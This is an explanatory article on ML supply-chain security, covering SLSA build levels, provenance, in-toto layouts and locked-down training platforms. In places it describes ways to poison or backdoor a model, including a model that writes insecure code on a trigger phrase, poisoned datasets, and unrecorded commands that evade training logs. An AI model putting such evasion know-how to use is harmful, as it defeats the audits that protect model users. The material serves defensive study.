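# Machine-learning pipelines with hermetic data, conversion and evaluation stages around a logged training run

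## Build-integrity rules and why a training run does not fit them

A build is any process that turns input files into output files, such as compiling source code into an application. Build integrity is the part of software security concerned with whether a finished program comes from the source code its makers published, by the process they describe, with nothing added on the way. The usual rules for protecting it require the makers to declare every input in advance, cut the build off from the network, and have a trusted platform sign a record of what happened.

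Making a machine-learning model also turns files into files, and several of the steps can follow those rules, but the training run mostly cannot. Some pipeline designs therefore apply the rules to the stages around training (data preparation, conversion of the trained model, and some evaluation) and only log the training itself. Judging this hybrid requires a little software-security vocabulary, then the exact rules.

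### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file. A function such as SHA-256 reads the whole file and returns 256 bits, and changing any bit of the file changes the digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so anyone who has the digest from a trusted source can check a copy of the file from anywhere. A manifest is a list of files with their digests. The manifest has a digest too, so one short string can identify the exact contents of a dataset of many terabytes.

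A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for a file or, more often, its digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show that the signed statement is true, or that the signer was the key's owner, since someone may have stolen the key.

An artifact is any file or set of files that a stage takes in or puts out. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example that a model reached a certain score on a test. Provenance is a record of the inputs used to make an artifact, the process that made it and the system that ran the process. In its stronger forms, provenance is an attestation signed by that system.

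An append-only log is a record that lets people add entries but not change or remove them unnoticed. Each entry commonly includes the digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later digest, and anyone who kept a copy of a later digest can see the mismatch. The log protects entries only after they are added, so it also preserves any that were false when written.

A trusted execution environment is processor hardware that shields a running program from the machine's operator. The hardware computes a digest of the software it loaded and signs it with a key held in the chip. A remote party can compare that digest with the expected one to check which program is running, but this does not show whether the program is good.

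### The SLSA build model

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), currently at version 1.2, is an industry standard under the Open Source Security Foundation that grades how well a build and its provenance resist tampering. The SolarWinds attack is one of the attacks that motivate it. The attacker compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have caught it.

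The model behind the standard describes a build platform shared by many users, called tenants. A tenant starts a build by supplying external parameters, which are plain values such as the address of a code repository. The control plane, the part of the platform that administrators run and tenants cannot reach, interprets these parameters, fetches a first set of dependencies, prepares a build environment and starts the job there. Dependencies are the artifacts that the build fetches, including source code, tools and configuration files. The tenant's own steps then run, and they may fetch more dependencies before writing the outputs. At the higher levels, the control plane also issues provenance for the whole process. The scheme treats source code as an ordinary dependency whose address is an external parameter, so it is easy to carry over to machine learning, where the most important input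 is often a dataset.

Version 1.2 defines three Build Levels above zero:

- Build Level 1 asks that provenance exist. It may be incomplete and unsigned, and forging it is trivial. It helps against mistakes.
- Build Level 2 asks that a hosted platform generate and sign the provenance. Tampering after the build then becomes detectable, and cheating during it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
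- Build Level 3 asks for a hardened platform. The tenant's build steps must have no access to the signing key, and builds must not be able to influence one another, even within one project.

A level applies to a single build and does not cover its input artifacts, including those produced by earlier stages in a chain.

### Isolated, hermetic and reproducible

Level 3 requires builds to be isolated, which SLSA defines as running in an environment "free of unintended external influence". Any outside influence must be requested by the build itself, so a build may download any file or send work to a remote service that the platform does not control. The platform must protect each build from leftovers of earlier jobs, interference from concurrent jobs, and poisoned caches. It also must not provide a service through which someone could influence the build remotely, unless the provenance records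 every such interaction as an external parameter.

Hermeticity is a stronger property. SLSA's *Requirements*, a page of the early version 0.1, defines a build as hermetic if all its steps, sources and dependencies, including the dependencies of dependencies, are "fully declared up front with immutable references" and the steps run with no network access. An immutable reference always points to the same artifact, typically because it includes the artifact's digest. The same page defines a build as reproducible if rerunning its steps on identical inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output.

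A small tokenization job shows the difference between isolated, hermetic and reproducible builds. Tokenization uses a fixed vocabulary file to turn text into the numbered word-pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads. Suppose a script downloads the latest vocabulary from a website, splits a million documents among eight parallel workers, and writes each piece of the result as soon as a worker finishes it. On a Level 3 platform this job is isolated, because no other job can interfere with it and it requested the download itself. It is not hermetic, because whoever controls the website can change the vocabulary at any time. If an engineer fetches the vocabulary beforehand, declares it and every other input by digest, and turns off the network, the job becomes hermetic. It is still not reproducible, because the workers finish in a different order each time, which changes the order of the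 pieces in the output file. Sorting the pieces before writing them removes this variation.

Reproducibility does not imply hermeticity either. With sorting added, the original script would give the same output every time the website served the same vocabulary. That makes it reproducible, because the definition only requires the same output from identical inputs, but with an open network nobody can be sure what the inputs were.

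Level 3 provenance has this gap too. SLSA requires a Level 3 platform to list all external parameters, but only requires "best effort" in listing dependencies. If an attacker swaps the vocabulary on the website, the platform can issue genuine, correctly signed provenance that is accurate in every field but omits the swapped file. A hermetic build closes the gap because the job cannot reach anything that its owners did not declare, so the declared list is complete. SLSA's *Security levels*, another page of version 0.1, gives this as the reason for the requirement. A reader can therefore conclude that a file missing from a hermetic build's list did not go into the build, whereas under Level 3 it may have.

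### What became of the hermetic requirement

According to SLSA, version 0.1 of its standard appeared in June 2021 with four levels. The fourth required two-person review of every change and a build that was hermetic and "parameterless", meaning that no user setting could affect the output except the choice of source and entry point. Builds also had to be reproducible unless the makers justified why they were not. This version was an alpha release, with a warning that Levels 3 and 4 in particular might change.

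Version 1.0 of SLSA, finalized on 19 April 2023, kept roughly the first three levels and deferred the fourth. The SLSA project explained that hermetic builds and some other deferred concepts were at significant risk of breaking changes, and that a small, stable standard was more valuable at that point. SLSA (2025) released the second release candidate of version 1.2 for comment in November 2025. This version added a track for source code but no fourth Build Level. According to its text, a hermetic requirement would demand substantial changes to both the platform and each individual build. Its list of possible additions, *Future directions*, includes pinned dependencies, hermetic builds, complete dependency lists and reproducible builds, which "may or may not" form part of a future Build Level 4.

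The working draft of the next SLSA version is inconsistent about Build Level 4. Its *Future directions* page no longer includes the entry and gives no reason, but the single-page edition of the same draft still contains it. Either the maintainers have dropped the idea and the single-page edition is out of date, or the removal is provisional. The draft also adds two relevant tracks, which SLSA's *Tracks* summarises. One grades how an organisation takes in third-party dependencies. The other covers tampering with the machines that run builds, and its third level calls for hardware that can measure and attest the system's state. Neither track makes a build hermetic, since an organisation can vet every package it takes in and still not know which of them a particular job read. For now, no current SLSA level covers hermetic builds, so a team that runs a hermetic stage has to use the 2021 definition.

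### From raw data to a served model

A recent open release illustrates the kind of pipeline these rules would apply to. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). The team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

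The raw data are web pages, program code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text that other models wrote. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon corpus, for example, are synthetic. Cleaning removes duplicates and low-quality documents, and tokenization turns the rest into numbers. Both are batch jobs that read and write files, much like ordinary builds.

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the system measures the error, called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. A procedure called the optimizer moves the weights in those directions, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. The next step starts from the updated weights. The system occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's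 state, from which training can resume.

In practice, "training" covers several such runs in a row. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data in four stages. Next, the team trained five specialised copies by reinforcement learning, which favours a model's successful attempts at tasks. They merged the five into one model and trained it further on demonstrations.

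Conversion turns the trained weights into the file that people will run, by changing the format or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. The K2 Team released 23 quantized builds. Evaluation runs the model on tests. The K2 Team evaluated throughout and used the findings to shape later data and training, so the pipeline does not strictly follow the listed order.

### Length, hardware and arithmetic

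A software build that takes an hour is slow, but training a large model can take weeks or months. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives effective pre-training times of 36 and 49 days for models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and estimates 215 days for a 40-billion-parameter model that was still in training. Such runs occupy hundreds of processors that work in lockstep. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 graphics processors (GPUs), where the failure of one GPU forced the whole job to restart and hardware problems came up almost every week. The engineers kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports that core hardware failed every four days on average, even after work on reliability.

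A long, expensive training run spread over many processors can still meet the definition of a hermetic build. A job can last 215 days with every input declared. The processors have to exchange data, but SLSA treats all the machines of a distributed build as one build environment, so that traffic can stay inside the boundary. Length and expense do change how people respond to failures. When an ordinary build fails, the developer fixes the script and runs it again from the start. Nobody wants to do that on day 180 of a training run, so people repair the run while it is in progress.

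Rounding also makes a training run hard to reproduce. Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the partial sums in different orders. Each small difference carries into the next training step, so two runs of the same recipe diverge.

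*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism on one machine from reproducibility across different hardware, two properties that people often conflate. Many machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. The result can still differ on another type of processor, so an outsider with other equipment cannot use this mode to check the original. Differences in arithmetic are only part of the cause. In a conventional set-up, the order in which the model sees its training data changes with the number of machines, and different processors generate different random numbers from the same seed.

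Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, also showed that these obstacles can be overcome. They fixed the order of every sum, made the data order independent of cluster size, and computed each random number directly from a seed and a position. They then trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way on 48 GPUs in 27.8 days of active training. Anyone can replay any one of its 80,957 steps on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. On the full cluster, their system ran about five times slower than a standard implementation of the same model. Partly for that reason, they trained on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the comparable OLMo 2 1B model had received, and their model scored lower on the main benchmark average, 25.4 against 31.9. Numerical nondeterminism can therefore be eliminated, at least at this size, but a fivefold slowdown is still prohibitive for a laboratory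 that spends most of its budget on one run.

### Interventions in documented runs

People steering the run are a more basic problem, because the inputs declared on the first day cannot include a decision someone makes in the seventh week. The classic documented case is OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the process, and the team's logbook was published alongside the model. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The team estimated another 70 or more automatic restarts.

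The loss also diverged repeatedly, climbing instead of falling. The engineers then lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which they chose by checking whether certain internal quantities still looked healthy. Early on, they tightened gradient clipping, a cap on how strongly one batch can move the weights, from 1.0 to 0.3. They switched to a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall, and switched back. They also upgraded Megatron, the underlying software library, during the run.

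These changes break different rules in version 0.1 of SLSA. Nobody had declared the new Megatron version as a dependency at the start. A learning rate changed by hand is a kind of user parameter that Level 4 excluded. The manual restarts break even Level 1, which allowed only one manual command, the one that starts the build script. The rules could still be applied by treating each stretch between restarts as a separate build, with a checkpoint as its declared input. The OPT run would then be a chain of more than a hundred builds, each of which might comply. But the choices that shaped the model, such as which checkpoint to return to and with what settings, would be made between builds, where the rules don't apply.

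Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had a similar history. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the loss spiked roughly 20 times during PaLM's training. Each time, the developers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The finished model had therefore not trained on quite the sequence of data they had prepared, and a manifest of the prepared dataset would not show the difference.

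Later teams moved some of this work into software. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a system for training the Ling models that detected spikes, skipped the affected updates and put their data back into later batches at random. If a spike persisted, the system lowered the learning rate. Donaghy and colleagues had a rule to skip five steps whenever the gradient exceeded a threshold, which happened twice in the whole run. Automatic rules are much easier to reconcile with a hermetic build than an engineer's judgement, because they are part of the code, which is a declared input. With fixed random seeds and reproducible arithmetic, the same inputs lead to the same skips, even though nobody can predict which batches the system will skip.

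People still have to intervene in automated runs, though. *K2-V2* (2025), on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, records a severe spike around step 464,000, after which the job restarted automatically and staff received a Slack message. The developers let training continue through a narrow spike, but a cluster of wide ones led to a rollback. There is also no agreement on which remedy a script should contain. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment with the skipping method, in which the system dropped a batch and restored the earlier optimizer state whenever the batch's loss exceeded the recent average by seven standard deviations. The spikes came back later. The paper's explanation is that the instability lies in the weights and the optimizer state, and that individual batches only expose it. If that is right, skipping data does not remove the cause, and engineers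 will keep meeting cases that their scripts do not cover.

The K2-Horizon team also based whole training stages on earlier results, so the complete recipe did not exist until the work was over. The planned reinforcement learning on mathematics made the smallest model's outputs too uniform, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training, so the team added a short extra stage to counter this. The largest model's final round of training targeted weaknesses that the team found by evaluating the merged model.

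A team could then, in principle, rerun the finished recipe from the beginning as a properly declared build. The OPEN-1B developers did something close to this. In an earlier run, they found a gradient that rose slowly from about 116 billion tokens onward, traced it to a fault in their own code, and fixed it before the run they released. A rerun is affordable for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, but with 375 billion it means paying for the most expensive stage twice.

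The current rules are more lenient on this point than the 2021 rules. Build Level 3 allows remote influence on a running build as long as the provenance records every interaction. Read literally, that clause means a run that engineers steer by hand for months could still count as isolated, though not as hermetic, if the platform recorded each command they gave.

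## The case for hermetic stages around a logged run

Google's April 2024 white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues) sets out much of the reasoning behind the hybrid design. It describes how the company was extending its software controls to models and datasets. The paper doesn't name the hybrid or present it as a single design, but following its advice for each stage would produce one.

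Google had been more optimistic six months earlier, in an October 2023 blog post. It argued that a training process is a build, that training data is a dependency, and that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning. But it recommended existing build platforms, such as GitHub Actions, only for training that needs no GPUs or TPUs (Google's own AI chips), which excludes practically every large language model.

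The white paper treats training as a build but lists several ways it differs from an ordinary one. Training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records. It depends on specialised hardware, which makes it harder to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can reach only what its operators allow. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let people "sideload" new data or code into a running process. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that higher SLSA levels are particularly hard for models to reach, because training is long, resource-intensive and "difficult to sandbox".

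The advice for the other stages is firmer. A team that cleans or otherwise transforms data should store the result as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document linking to the original. Quantization also creates a new artifact that needs provenance. Evaluation relied on implicit trust in the evaluator at the time, but Google was considering trusted execution environments and signed scores.

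The company's view of training had not changed much by October 2025, when Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, repeated the point about ad hoc steps outside any central configuration. The restatement adds no new evidence, but it agrees with the published histories of OPT-175B and K2-Horizon.

### Three ways to record provenance

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record which files went into a model. One of them, explicit logging, puts the recording code into the libraries that jobs use to read datasets and save checkpoints. It misses any file that a script reads some other way. The libraries also run inside the job, so anyone who controls the job can bypass them on purpose.

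Log harvesting uses the records that storage systems already keep of every file access. The storage system is outside the job, so the job's owner cannot simply leave out a read. But these logs are very low-level: an entry might record that job 48213 read file part-00817, and someone would still have to work out which version of which dataset contained that file and which model the job was training. Google had done similar reconstruction before. *Managing Google's data lake* describes Goods, a system that crawled the company's internal infrastructure and catalogued datasets after the fact, while engineers worked as usual.

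With an execution sandbox, each job submits a manifest of its inputs and outputs. The sandbox blocks access to anything else and records every read and write. This is close to a hermetic build, and the white paper calls it the ideal for both training and data preparation. The drawback is that the company has to require every workflow to run inside the sandbox.

Log harvesting is therefore Google's second choice for training. According to a footnote in the white paper, sandboxing protects provenance from tampering while the platform generates it, but doing this for training "seems difficult and costly". Storage logs might reduce the work by supplying what the training platform cannot attest. Google was considering this idea in 2024, and the paper reports no test of it.

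The hybrid uses the sandbox for the surrounding stages and the other two methods for training, where each provides a check on the other. Suppose a training job's own record lists 4,000 files and the storage log shows it read 4,003. The extra three may be harmless settings files, but an investigator knows to look at them. Neither record would show data that reached the job without passing through storage, such as text that another model sent over the network.

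### What Google and others have built since

By September 2025 Google had systems that resemble parts of this plan. *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* (Novak, Deutscher and colleagues) describes "event sensors" in the company's storage and processing systems. For each read, write or deletion, a sensor sends a central log the identifiers of the job and the storage location, the action, and some privacy and security metadata. The paper also describes "semantic sensors", a logging library that applications use to declare what they did, for example that they anonymised dataset 123. Event sensors are close to log harvesting and semantic sensors to explicit logging, although the paper does not present them as an implementation of the 2024 plan.

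They also report, as the earlier paper did not, that automatic records can produce an "overconnected" graph when many teams share a system. If one service copies files for forty teams, for example, the log may link every team's model to every file the service copied. Google corrects such graphs with declarations by the people who ran the jobs, so it still relies partly on human accounts, which log harvesting was meant to avoid.

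Google has also adopted part of the sandbox idea. Its training systems must declare all their inputs and outputs before a job starts, so that a policy engine can check whether the job may use those datasets. The check happens early partly because discovering unsuitable data halfway through a large run would waste a lot of computing time. These controls are mainly meant to keep personal or restricted data out of models. The paper does not describe any signed provenance that an outsider could check, so the records are more useful to Google's own investigators than to someone who downloads a model.

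Elsewhere, much of the work has gone into signing finished files. OpenSSF, the foundation behind SLSA, describes a model hub that verifies signatures made with Sigstore, a free signing service. It also describes a public log that records every signing event. In a talk listed by OpenSSF (2025), Mihai Maruseac, a co-author of the white paper, proposed extending coverage to datasets and other associated files, with a single manifest for everything. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) goes further and describes a prototype that uses trusted hardware to collect evidence from training through to deployment.

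General practice is well behind these projects. Industry groups such as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) have asked for provenance from data to deployment (*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, 2025). But *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that developers still rarely cryptographically bind their claims about data, code and build environment to the artifacts they describe.

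### A reference pipeline

The pipeline below is an example of the hybrid. It combines Google's advice with SLSA's provenance format and does not describe any particular company's system.

A team starts with a raw snapshot, R, which is a frozen copy of the text it has collected. It cleans and tokenizes R into D, a set of large files called shards. Training on D produces a series of checkpoints, K. The team selects one checkpoint or merges several to get the released weights, W, and converts W into Q, the file people will run. The team then tests Q and publishes the scores, S.

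| Artifact | Declared in advance | Blocked | Signer | Contents of the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, raw snapshot | Sources to include | Changes after the freeze | Data team | Manifest digest, origins, collection dates |
| D, tokenized shards | R, scripts, vocabulary, settings, random seeds | Network, undeclared files | Control plane of the build platform | Digests of all inputs, manifest of D |
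| K, checkpoints | D, training code, initial settings | Overwriting of D, old checkpoints or log entries | Training platform | Checkpoint digest, step number, previous checkpoint, digest of the latest log entry |
| W, released weights | Chosen checkpoints, merging script | Network, undeclared files | Control plane, then the publisher | Digests of the checkpoints and of W, method of merging |
| Q, converted file | W, converter, settings, any sample data | Network, undeclared files | Control plane of the build platform | Digests of all inputs and of Q |
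| S, scores | Q, test questions, test software, settings | Network, where the tests allow it | Evaluation platform | Scores, digests of Q and of the tests |

Collecting the raw text cannot be hermetic, because a web crawler has to use the network. The controls start when the team freezes the collection. The signature on R shows which pages the team had, but not whether anyone had planted something in them. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a dataset imported at intervals is easy to sign, but records that a live service writes continuously, such as anonymised search logs, may need a more specialised approach.

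The step from R to D usually takes several jobs, such as removing duplicates, filtering and tokenizing, each with its own output and provenance. SLSA's recommended provenance format has fields for what the attestation needs. The external parameters hold the user's request, "resolvedDependencies" holds the digests of the inputs, "builder.id" identifies the platform, and "subject" holds the digests of the outputs.

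Even at Level 3, SLSA allows a job to compute the digests of its own outputs and the control plane to sign them unchecked. An attacker gains little from this in an ordinary build, because the job could download a foreign file and output it anyway. A hermetic job cannot download files, so a false digest would defeat the purpose of isolating it. For example, a corrupted tokenization script could contain the digest of a poisoned dataset stored elsewhere and report it as the digest of its output. The script needs only 32 bytes for this, however large the dataset is. The control plane of a hermetic stage should therefore compute the output digests itself.

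People may intervene during training, and the platform records what they do. It signs every checkpoint together with the digest of the latest log entry, which fixes the checkpoint's place in the run's history. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing all checkpoints when a long job runs on shared machines, because an attacker could otherwise interrupt the job and make it resume from a corrupted checkpoint. Google's signing library supported this in 2024, but it was off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them causes delays. A real model goes through several training runs, each with its own D and K.

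W has two signers because different people may train and publish a model. A trainer who does not fully trust the publisher, or the storage system between them, can use the first signature to check that the published weights are the right ones. The scores refer to the digest of Q, not just to a model's name, because one name can cover many different files.

### Matching one stage's inputs to another's outputs

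Signing each artifact does not by itself connect the stages. Someone could tokenize R correctly, sign D, and then train on something else. in-toto, an open-source framework for securing software supply chains, addresses this with a signed plan called a layout. The layout lists the steps, the people or systems allowed to sign for each, and rules about the input files (materials) and output files (products). Whoever carries out a step produces a signed "link" file that records the path and SHA-256 digest of each material and product.

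For the training step, the rules on materials could include these two:

```
MATCH shards/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM tokenize
DISALLOW *
```

The first rule accepts a file in the shards folder if the tokenization step recorded a product with the same path and digest. The second rejects every file that no earlier rule has accepted. If someone changes a single bit of a shard between the two steps, its digest no longer matches, so the first rule doesn't accept it and the second rejects it, which makes verification fail. (A complete layout would also have rules for the training code and settings.) Similar rules connect R to D, K to W, W to Q, and Q to S.

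The second rule is essential because in-toto accepts any file that no rule forbids. However, a MATCH rule does not detect missing shards, so an attacker could remove all the documents on some topic and the remaining files would still match. To prevent this, the layout can use a REQUIRE rule for the manifest of D, and the training job can check that it has every shard on the manifest.

in-toto can also handle a step that nobody can reduce to one command. A tool called in-toto-record notes the materials when the step starts and the products when it stops, and people can do whatever they like in between. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* includes such a step, in which a developer edits source code by hand. A logged training run fits the same form, with D going in and K coming out.

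However, the tool records only the files the user tells it to. This is what the white paper calls explicit logging, and it has the same coverage problem. The gap hardly matters for a hermetic stage, because the sandbox prevents the job from using anything else. For the training run, a perfect match between D and the recorded materials shows that the declared shards were the right ones, but not that the run used nothing else, so the hybrid also needs the storage logs.

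When several parties sign link files for the same step, in-toto checks that they report identical materials and products. For example, two separate platforms could both tokenize R, so an attacker would have to compromise both. The check works only for reproducible steps, so it cannot cover ordinary training runs.

### Whether a logged run can meet Level 3

SLSA Level 3 permits remote influence if the provenance captures "all such interactions". A defender of the hybrid can therefore argue that the rule is aimed only at unrecorded influence, and that merely logging the training run is not an exemption from it. Whether a training run can meet the condition depends on how strictly "all" is interpreted.

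Some interventions are easy to capture. If an engineer lowers the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0002 at step 40,000, the provenance must record both the new value and the step, because the same change a thousand steps later would lead to different weights. SLSA's definitions fit this a little awkwardly, since they describe external parameters as inputs that the control plane uses to initialize a build, and a command in the seventh week comes after initialization. But the platform can issue the provenance when the run ends, and the format can hold a list of timed commands.

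Capturing all interactions is much harder. If an engineer runs a script called fix.py on the training machines, the command alone doesn't show what the script does, so the platform also has to keep the script or its digest. It also has to cover every route into the run, including the job scheduler, live settings, debuggers and remote logins to hundreds of machines. SLSA's provenance format defines completeness at Level 3 to mean that there is "no additional mechanism for an external party to influence the build". A log cannot establish that on its own, because an influence that bypassed the log leaves no trace in it. The platform therefore has to block every route that it does not record. Remote logins are especially difficult, because a person who has one can start a program that receives further commands without the platform recording them.

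The control plane must also generate or verify the record, so a logbook that engineers write, like the one for OPT-175B, does not qualify. A team could still attach such a logbook under SLSA as a "byproduct", a file kept for debugging or investigating incidents.

SLSA also treats a platform's administrators as trusted. Settings that the platform controls count as internal parameters, which the provenance may omit. If the same team trains the model and runs the cluster, it could restart the job with different settings and treat the change as routine administration. The clause is effective only if different people steer the run and operate the platform.

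Even a complete list might be of little use to verifiers, who are supposed to compare external parameters with the values they expect, because nobody knows beforehand which emergency repairs a run will need. SLSA warns that a list of commands is "likely impractical to verify" and suggests keeping the commands in a source repository, so that the external parameters only have to name the repository. A training team could adapt this by committing each change to a repository, having a second person approve it, and letting the run apply only approved changes. The provenance would then list each approved version as a dependency. This would leave a readable history but slow down urgent repairs.

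SLSA's wording also leaves a way around the clause, which covers services that the platform opens but leaves a build free to fetch things for itself. Suppose the training script downloads a settings file every hundred steps from a server that the engineers control. They can steer the run through that file, but because the build requested it, it counts as a dependency, and SLSA requires only a "best effort" to list dependencies. The definition of completeness could be read as forbidding this, but the lenient reading is more plausible, because the strict one would also forbid a build that downloads the latest version of a package, which SLSA plainly allows. A Level 3 label on a training run could therefore mean little unless the team has also ruled out such downloads or recorded them all.

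Level 2 suits most logged runs better because it allows some external parameters to be missing from the provenance. A run could reach Level 3 under the strict reading if everything that influenced it passed through one recorded gateway, but it would then be much like a locked-down training service, one of the alternatives to the hybrid.

### The economic argument

A mixed rating, with D and Q at Level 3 and K at Level 2, is possible because SLSA rates each build separately. The project explains that if a build's level depended on its inputs, an organisation would have to start at the beginning of its supply chain and work forward, and nobody further along could make progress in the meantime. It says this lesson came from deploying other security controls at Google. The white paper similarly describes supply-chain integrity as a "ladder to climb" rather than an all-or-nothing "moonshot".

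The stages around the training run are easier to make hermetic than the run itself. Engineers have to list the inputs of a tokenization or conversion job and make it work without a network, but they can then rerun it as often as they like, which they cannot do with a training run that takes months.

The benefit is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose users discover that Q writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If conversion is reproducible as well as hermetic, investigators can convert W again on a separate platform and compare the result with Q. If the two files are identical, nobody tampered with the output of the original conversion. Investigators can check D against R in the same way. They can then look for the behaviour in the training checkpoints. If it persists once it appears, a binary search of a hundred checkpoints takes about seven tests to find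 the first one that shows it. The investigators can then concentrate on the log entries and training data from the interval just before that checkpoint.

The raw text in R may still have been poisoned from the start, or the declared converter may itself contain the malicious code, in which case a rerun reproduces the damage. But the investigators know exactly which text and which converter to examine. If a company learns that a dataset was poisoned or a training platform was attacked, it can also use the records to look up which models are affected. Chaudhuri and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting provenance.

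The economic argument has a weakness, though. SLSA's ratings are independent partly so that organisations can start with the riskiest components, while the hybrid starts with those that are easiest to make hermetic. An attacker who can no longer tamper with tokenization or conversion may turn to the training run, where one unrecorded command could change the weights in a way nobody could detect by reading them. Whether the hybrid makes an attack harder therefore depends on who can reach the training machines. The attacker has lost the easier options if only a few people have access and their commands go through the recorded interface, but the easiest route may still be open if hundreds of engineers can log in directly.

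## Two alternatives: locking down the run, or signing claims at every stage

If hermetic stages push attackers towards the training run, one response is to lock down the run as well. Another is to rely less on isolating each stage, and instead to sign claims about every artifact and check them before the artifact moves to the next stage. The hybrid falls between these two alternatives, and there is a good argument for preferring either one to it.

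### The case for closing the run

The training run determines most of what a model does, and tampering with it is especially hard to detect afterwards. An ordinary rerun can expose a change to a reproducible conversion, but not one to the training run. On this view, the hybrid applies its strictest controls to stages that are easy to check afterwards and its loosest to the training run, which is nearly impossible to check.

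*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with model training. An intern on the team has legitimate access, and a log is weak protection against someone with that access because a harmful command can look like a routine one.

Locking down the run would also settle the argument about SLSA's condition that the provenance capture "all" interactions, because a platform that offers no way to intervene in a running job has no interactions to capture.

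### Taking custom code away from users

The simplest way to lock down a run is to let only the platform's operators decide what code it executes. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind from Ghent University. The prototype produces an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the datasets, software and settings behind a model.

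An engineer submits a dataset, a model file and settings such as the batch size through a web interface. A worker machine downloads them and trains the model with a fixed workflow inside a container, a packaged software environment separated from the rest of the machine. The container has a read-only file system and no administrator rights. The worker then computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, writes a signed in-toto link file, and generates and signs the AIBOM. The engineer cannot skip any of these steps, and anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures.

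Explicit logging was weak because a job's owner could bypass the recording code. Here the owner cannot do so, because they have no remote login and cannot submit a script. Vandendriessche and colleagues consider this restriction essential. They looked at adding recording to ordinary notebooks and training tools instead, but concluded that this would allow unobserved steps.

Recording added little time in a test on a machine with a consumer graphics card. Training for 5 epochs (passes through the data) took 13.1 seconds on average, and producing the AIBOM took 0.39 seconds. With 100 epochs, training took 230.8 seconds and producing the AIBOM took 0.38. The overhead fell from about 3% to under 0.2% because the platform produces the AIBOM once per job, however long the job lasts. The test varied only the number of epochs. Digests take longer to compute for larger files, so the result does not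 apply directly to a dataset of many terabytes.

Some routes for an attacker remain. A Keras model file can contain a "Lambda layer", which holds arbitrary code that runs when a program loads the file. The platform blocks this with a safe loading mode, but if that mode fails, the user's code runs on the worker. Because the worker also signs the results, code that escaped its container could produce false records with genuine signatures. The prototype uses a single key pair for everything it attests, and the AIBOM does not yet include digests of the platform's own code. The platform also accepts a poisoned dataset if its format is valid.

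Locking down the run heavily restricts researchers, who cannot write their own training loop, use a framework the operators have not vetted, or repair a run in progress. The prototype supports only TensorFlow, and only classification and regression on tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a reference architecture and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. The service would suit a small company that wants a certified classifier, but the engineers who trained OPT-175B could not have worked this way.

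### Putting the run in trusted hardware

AIBoMGen's users have to trust whoever operates the platform. Atlas, the prototype from Intel Labs, is designed for cases where the operator may be the attacker. In its threat model, the company that rents out the machines, the hub that distributes the model, and even the model's producer may be dishonest. Atlas's users still have to trust the hardware, the people who verify the records, and the service that stores them.

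Spoczynski and colleagues run the pipeline inside Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment that protects a whole virtual machine. A program called the attestation client computes the digest of every artifact that enters or leaves the pipeline. It also tracks changes to the weights, settings and configuration while the job runs. At the end, it signs this record and measurements of the hardware and software with a key that the trusted environment generated.

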